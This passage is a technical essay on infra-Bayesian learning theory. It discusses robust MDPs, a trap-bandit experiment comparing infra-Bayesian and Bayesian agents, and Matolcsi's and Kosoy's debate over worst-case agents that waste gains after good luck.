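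Most research on robust MDPs makes assumptions that remove much of the learning problem. Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard framework, in which the agent already knows the set of possible transitions and computes a policy for the worst case. Appel and Kosoy note that most work on learning robust policies also assumes that each set is a ball of distributions around a central one, and that the agent trains on the central one. These assumptions suit a robot that practises in a simulator before entering a real building that differs slightly from the simulation, but not an agent that has no good simulator and must learn from the real world which sets describe it.

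Appel and Kosoy mention one study in which the agent does learn from the robust process itself, but each set in that study is either a single distribution or a set the agent already knows. They also cite a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games with regret proportional to √T, which requires the agent to see its opponent's actions. An infra-Bayesian agent normally can't see which distribution nature chooses, so it can't use this algorithm. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret without that information.

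### What makes a working agent explore

The agent that Aryal and colleagues implemented uses none of these algorithms. At each step it takes the option with the highest worst-case expected value, breaking ties at random. It has no exploration bonus and no optimism about hypotheses.

In one test, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single precise prior over two-armed bandits, so it had no Knightian uncertainty. The agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in all four bandits they tried. In another test, the agent played Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the player to leave a second box behind. The agent chose optimally at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew all the rules and payoffs beforehand, so it had nothing to explore.

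The experiment on learning under Knightian uncertainty uses a bandit with a possible trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky rather than safe, the arm with the higher probability also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The reported losses are consistent with a 1% chance per pull and a game of 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent starts with equal probabilities for the two arrangements of the arms, but has no prior probability for whether the world is risky.

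The comparison agents are Bayesians that do assign such a probability. One kind always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, meaning it draws a hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current probabilities and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The table gives each agent's loss compared with a player who knows everything about the world.

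| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median loss | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
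| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it does much worse than the Bayesians.

Its median loss there is 39.6 out of a possible 40, so it typically plays the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. The agent learns which arm pays better and then avoids it. The two arms look the same at first, so the agent picks one at random. If that arm pays 1, it is probably the better-paying arm. In the worst case the world is risky and the better-paying arm is the one with the trap, so the agent switches to the other.

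Exploration here is a by-product of acting. The agent has to pull some arm, and every pull gives it information about both, because one arm must be good and the other bad. It never gives up expected reward to learn. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the safe worlds, this happens because no number of ordinary payments can make the agent drop its assumption about the trap.

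An optimist would make the opposite mistake by assuming that the world is safe and playing the higher-reward arm until the first catastrophe. In a risky world, it would have about a 63% chance of a catastrophe in 100 rounds, close to the rate for the Bayesians with the wrong prior. In a safe world, it gains 0.4 more per round than the infra-Bayesian agent, so it would need 2,500 safe rounds to make up for one loss of 1,000.

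The experiment also doesn't test a prior over credal sets, because the agent pools the safe and risky worlds into one hypothesis. If it treated them as two hypotheses, each with its own probability, each would contain just one precise model, and the mixture rule would make the agent a Bayesian. A fairer test of the mixture would need several hypotheses that each contain more than one model, as Promising and Open do.

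Even then, this agent would rarely explore, because it considers only the next reward. In the two-machine game with a probability of 0.1 on Promising, one play of R has a mixture value of 0.08 and one play of S has a value of 0.5. The agent would play S in every round, however long the game is, and would try R only if the probability of Promising were above 0.625. The mixture agent has a far lower threshold because it compares policies for the whole game. Aryal and colleagues list decisions over several steps as future work.

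## Careless behaviour after better-than-worst outcomes

A worst-case agent can also be too careless. A policy's guaranteed value depends only on how it performs in the environments that are worst for it. If the agent does better than its worst case, it may be able to throw away part of its gains without lowering any guaranteed value, and the mixture rule then doesn't penalize the waste.

### Free waste in the two-machine game

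Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and R yields 1 point in each of the first 50, so the agent now has 50 points. Under Promising, R will yield at least 0.8 in every remaining round, so an agent that stays with R will finish with at least 90. But the testing policy's guaranteed value under Promising is only 80, because R might have yielded 0.8 every time. The agent can therefore waste up to 10 points and still finish with 80. Under Open, the guaranteed value is 49.5. The agent already has more than that, so its total can't fall below the guaranteed value however much it wastes.

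For example, a policy could respond to fifty payments of 1 by playing S for 33 rounds before going back to R. Under Promising it would still earn at least

50 + 33 × 0.5 + 17 × 0.8 = 80.1.

With a probability of 0.1 on Promising, this policy and the testing policy both have a mixture value of 52.55, the highest of any policy. Yet if R would have kept yielding 1, the agent loses 16.5 points because of the break.

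An ordinary Bayesian agent following its best policy would not take this break if it thought R was likely to keep giving high rewards. Its expected total averages over every history it considers possible, so a bad choice after any of them lowers the total at least slightly. The infra-Bayesian agent averages only over the worst case of each hypothesis, and fifty rewards of 1 may not occur in any of those cases.

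### Patterns that no hypothesis predicts

David Matolcsi, a mathematician who had studied the theory under Kosoy, described several cases of this kind in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). In the first, the agent sees one bit per round and loses 10 points whenever the bit is 1. It also loses 1 point whenever it plays action Y, but loses nothing for playing action X. The bits don't depend on its actions, so it should always play X. A policy could instead play Y as long as the bits read 010101 and so on, then switch permanently to X once they break this pattern.

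The policy is plainly foolish, but it can have low infra-regret. Suppose each hypothesis gives an interval for the chance of a 1 in every round, whichever action the agent takes. If the upper end of the interval is 0.9 or less, nature can't keep the pattern going for long, and the agent plays Y in at most 20 rounds on average. If the upper end is above 0.9, nature can keep the pattern going for longer, but the agent then loses only about 6 points a round, 5 from the bits and 1 from playing Y. Nature can make it lose at least 9 a round by producing as many 1s as possible. So the flaw hardly affects the worst case under any of these hypotheses. However, in a world that produces 010101 repeatedly, the agent plays Y forever.

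The flaw is also possible in ordinary learning theory. If an agent's hypotheses are all precise bandits, where each action gives a 1 with some fixed probability, the pattern soon breaks under each of them. The policy then wastes only about 2 points in total on average, however long the game lasts.

An infra-Bayesian designer can rule out the flaw by adding to the class the partial hypothesis that every odd-numbered bit is 0. Under this hypothesis, an agent that always plays X loses at most 5 points a round, while the flawed policy can lose 6. The flawed policy therefore has an infra-regret of 1 a round, so no policy that learns the class can have this flaw.

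The hypothesis can describe just part of the pattern. Matolcsi also considers a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square number above 1). No model with finitely many states predicts this sequence, so even an ordinary learner with all such models on its list may play Y whenever it sees the sequence. But a simple partial hypothesis is true of it: every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0, and the rest are unconstrained. The losses per round are as follows.

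| What nature does under this hypothesis | Cost to an agent that plays X | Cost to an agent that plays Y on the square-free sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Produces a 1 wherever it may | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Produces the square-free sequence | 6.08 | 7.08 |

The square-free sequence is the worst case for the flawed agent, so the flaw adds 0.41 points a round to the agent's infra-regret. The hypothesis leaves 0.59 points a round of the agent's good luck unexplained, which is less than the 1 point a round the agent wastes. In general, a true hypothesis rules out steady waste that exceeds the luck it leaves unexplained. This is an advantage over precise hypotheses, and I think it is the best answer to this group of examples.

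These examples concern policies that only have low infra-regret. The policy with the highest mixture value can do better. Suppose the agent's actions don't affect the limits that any hypothesis puts on the bits, and that under one hypothesis each bit is a fair coin toss. Replacing Y with X after some run of bits can't raise the agent's worst-case expected loss under any hypothesis, and it lowers the expected loss under the coin hypothesis. The best policy therefore never plays Y. Matolcsi gives the corresponding argument for ordinary Bayesian agents. But the gain is tiny, because any particular run of 100 bits has a probability of about one in 10³⁰ under the coin hypothesis. An agent that only approximates the best policy would miss the difference.

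### Messages in Morse code

Matolcsi's second case is more serious because it affects the best policy too. The costs are the same as before, but the agent no longer knows that its actions have no effect on the bits. It experiments and finds no connection. Then the bits start to repeat a message in Morse code, which says that the agent's actions haven't mattered so far, but that if it plays Y until round 1,000, it will get 1,000 rounds of 0s. The agent does so, but the promised 0s don't come. A new message contains an apology and the same promise for round 10,000, and so on.

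A Bayesian agent may fall for this repeatedly. Suppose its prior gives each truthful promise a fairly high probability, and all its other hypotheses make Morse code very unlikely. Once it has read the message a few times, it gives the promise a probability of at least one half. Playing Y at round t costs 1 now and may save 10 at around round 10t, so with a discount γ it is worthwhile if

½ × 10 × γ^(9t) > 1.

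When γ is close to 1, this holds until t is about 0.18/(1 − γ). The agent's effective lifetime is about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so the messages can fool it for about 18% of that lifetime, however patient it is. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, because each promise concerns a fixed number of rounds. The learning theorem still doesn't protect the agent, because the true environment, in which all the promises are false, is not among its hypotheses.

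An infra-Bayesian agent with a similar prior has the same problem, and may be even easier to fool. Suppose its only other hypothesis leaves the bits entirely open. The worst case under that hypothesis is a 1 every round, so each 0 in a message leaves the agent 10 points better off than in the worst case. If more than a tenth of the bits are 0s, these gains cover its losses from playing Y, provided it stops when the messages stop. Complying then doesn't lower its guaranteed value under the open hypothesis, so the promise determines what the agent does, however improbable it was initially.

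The agent needs a hypothesis under which the bits spell out messages whatever the agent does. Under that hypothesis, it would lose 1 per round by playing Y and gain nothing, and it would have to weigh this loss against the possible gain if the promise is true. Matolcsi thinks a prior that favours simple hypotheses might solve the problem, since "do what the message says" is no simpler than "do the opposite". But such a prior might protect an ordinary Bayesian just as well, so the case gives little reason to prefer one theory to the other.

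### The hot stove

In the third case, the agent has already learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but it has no model of anything else. It is raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, which is what it would expect if nature were as hostile as possible. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. Suppose the sunshine and the coin are together worth 3 points to the agent, and a burn loses it 2. A hostile nature would never give the agent 3 points in order to take away 2, so the agent's guaranteed value doesn't depend on what it does after such luck, and it has no reason to avoid the stove.

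Matolcsi calls the story "somewhat unfair", because the problem disappears if the agent has a hypothesis that explains most of its luck. The claim is also only that the agent can now touch the stove and still have low infra-regret. The agent may have another reason not to touch it.

The best policy can also have this problem. Suppose we add a hypothesis called Lull to the two-machine game and give it a probability of one in a billion, taken from Open's share. Under Lull, R pays 1 for 50 rounds, nothing for the next 33, and 1 for the last 17. A policy that takes a 33-round break from R after fifty payments of 1 earns 83.5 under Lull, the most any policy could earn there. The testing policy sees a 0 in round 51, plays S from then on, and earns 74.5. The two policies have equal guaranteed values under both Promising and Open, so Lull breaks the tie, and every policy with the highest mixture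 value takes the break.

If the first 50 payments had been 0.8, the same break would have lowered the agent's guaranteed value under Promising by 9.9 points, and a one-in-a-billion hypothesis could not have outweighed that loss. Because the agent was lucky, it can take the break without lowering its guaranteed value under either of its main hypotheses, so a very improbable one determines its choice.

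Adding the hypothesis that R pays 1 every round can prevent this, even if that hypothesis is much less probable than Lull. Under the new hypothesis, the agent would lose 16.5 points by taking the break, while under Lull it would lose only half a point by playing R once more. The agent will therefore keep playing R if the new hypothesis is more than one thirty-third as probable as Lull.

### A limit on average bad luck

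A designer can't write a separate hypothesis for every kind of luck. Matolcsi discusses a more general fix, which is to include a family of hypotheses in which the stove always burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most c per round, for many values of c. If things go fairly well, the agent then concludes that there must be some general limit on nature, and touching the stove is a pure loss again.

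It is hard to say what period the average should cover. A fixed window, such as "at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds", fails if good and bad observations come in longer and longer runs, like the coin flips in runs of doubling length that defeated the Bayesian forecaster. Eventually a bad run fills any fixed window, which refutes every hypothesis of this kind.

The other option is to average over the agent's whole life, but then the hypothesis has to depend on the discount rate γ or the number of rounds T. Learnability requires infra-regret to vanish under each hypothesis as γ approaches 1 or T grows, so the hypothesis has to stay the same while they change. Matolcsi's example is a hypothesis that the stove will burn the agent at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and will then turn things to gold. An agent could test this only by spending about half its life touching stoves. If the number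 of burns were fixed at 10,000, a sufficiently patient agent could test the hypothesis in a small fraction of its life.

The same thing happens in the two-machine game. Suppose that under one hypothesis, R pays 0 in at most a tenth of the rounds and 1 in the rest. Playing R throughout then guarantees an average of 0.9 a round. To get close to this, the agent has to accept about T/10 payments of 0 before it gives up on R. If R never pays, as Open allows, the agent loses about 0.05T in total, which is 0.05 a round however long the game is. If the hypothesis allowed only ten payments of 0, the agent would lose about 5 points in a game of any length.

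Matolcsi saw no third way to define the average, but a limit on the running average may be a partial one. Such a limit could require that, after the first 1,000 rounds, the average loss from everything else since the start never exceeds c. This definition uses neither γ nor T, and the stove hypotheses built on it are learnable together, because never touching the stove is the best policy under all of them. If the running average converges, a hypothesis with c just above the final value leaves almost no room for waste. If good and bad rounds come in runs of doubling length, the running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. The agent then needs a c of about two thirds, and if its life ends when the average is at one third, it could have wasted up to a third of a point per round. The theorem on infra-POMDPs with finitely many states doesn't cover such hypotheses either,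 because tracking a running average takes infinitely many states.

### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy first replied that an agent which touches the stove is exploring. It is testing hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes good, and a learning agent has to do this. People who played with chemicals may once have looked foolish, but their experiments led to fertilizers, medicines and plastics. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the example has already explored, since the stove has burned it many times. It seems odd that a change in the weather should remove the guarantee that it will keep its hand away.

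Lull supports both Kosoy and Matolcsi. The agent takes the break because of a hypothesis that favours it, as Kosoy said. But it is willing to act on such an improbable hypothesis only because of earlier luck, which is what Matolcsi found odd.

Kosoy then accepted that a bound on infra-regret doesn't rule out touching the stove, but doubted that a natural algorithm would do it. An optimistic algorithm has no reason to touch the stove unless some plausible hypothesis recommends it. I think this shows that an agent can learn well without this kind of waste, even though the guarantee permits it.

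The reply still depends on what counts as plausible. The simplest optimist accepts any hypothesis the data have not refuted. It would follow Lull from the start, because Lull guarantees 83.5 and Promising only 80. The reply also depends on the algorithm following a reasonable policy for the hypothesis it picks. The policy with the 33-round break is one of the best for Promising, so an optimist could follow Promising and still take the break.

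To exclude such policies, Kosoy proposed a stricter standard. A policy is robustly optimal for a hypothesis if it is the limit, as noise shrinks to zero, of policies that are optimal for the hypothesis with that noise added. Game theorists similarly assume that players occasionally make mistakes, in order to discard equilibria that depend on careless behaviour in situations that should never arise. Suppose the noise gives every run of payments between 0.8 and 1 some small probability. Fifty payments of 1 can then happen by chance, and taking a break after them lowers the expected total, so a policy that takes the break is not robustly optimal for Promising.

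Kosoy first suggested that a learning agent should converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis, but then withdrew the suggestion, saying that "this desideratum makes no sense". More than one hypothesis can be true at once, and they may require different policies. For example, Promising and Open can both be true, but the best policy for Promising is to play R, while the best policy for Open is to play S.

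A weaker version would require the agent to converge to a robustly optimal policy for some refinement of a true hypothesis, meaning a narrower hypothesis within it. Kosoy tested this on an example with two observations and two actions. Observation p carries no loss and q a loss of 1, while action a carries no loss and b a loss of 0.1. If the agent's hypothesis leaves the observations entirely open, always playing a is the only robustly optimal policy. A second policy plays b if it has just seen p, and a otherwise. It is also optimal, though not robustly, because the agent loses the extra 0.1 only after seeing p, which spares it the loss of 1 from q. The noise requirement excludes this policy for the open hypothesis, but one refinement says that playing b after p makes p appear again. Under that refinement, playing b is a sensible way to avoid a loss of 1, so the weaker version permits the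 behaviour it was supposed to exclude.

The second policy would fail the standard if the agent knew that the observations were fixed in advance and didn't depend on its actions. But expressing this in the theory would require a version of nature that can't see everything the agent does. Kosoy guessed that the standard might be consistent if the agent could also make random choices that nature can't observe. Allowing such choices would rule out at least some of the problems involving a predictor, like Newcomb's, that the theory aims to handle.

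Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent may sometimes have to touch the stove. With a rich enough prior, it never fully learns that the stove always burns, because touching it might still help in some way the agent hasn't ruled out. An agent with a perfect model of its world would know that the stove always burns, but it would also never be surprised. This justifies some continued testing, but it doesn't explain why an agent should test more after unrelated good luck, and the exchange produced no standard that forbids this. The regret bounds that Kosoy and Appel have since published don't supply one, because infra-regret doesn't count this kind of waste.

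Matolcsi concluded that infra-Bayesianism is better equipped than classical learning theory to give guarantees in general environments, but that the guarantees proved so far are weak. To avoid careless behaviour, the agent needs hypotheses detailed enough to explain most of its good luck, and Matolcsi was sceptical that anyone could say much about which hypotheses would be both detailed enough and small enough to fit inside a realistic agent. Kosoy was more hopeful and thought it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and manageable. A version of Solomonoff's prior with limited computing resources almost works, and fails only because some problems seem too hard to compute. Deep learning also shows that simple algorithms can do well in many areas. This makes a rich and manageable prior more believable, but it doesn't show that its hypotheses would explain enough of an agent's luck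 to prevent careless behaviour.
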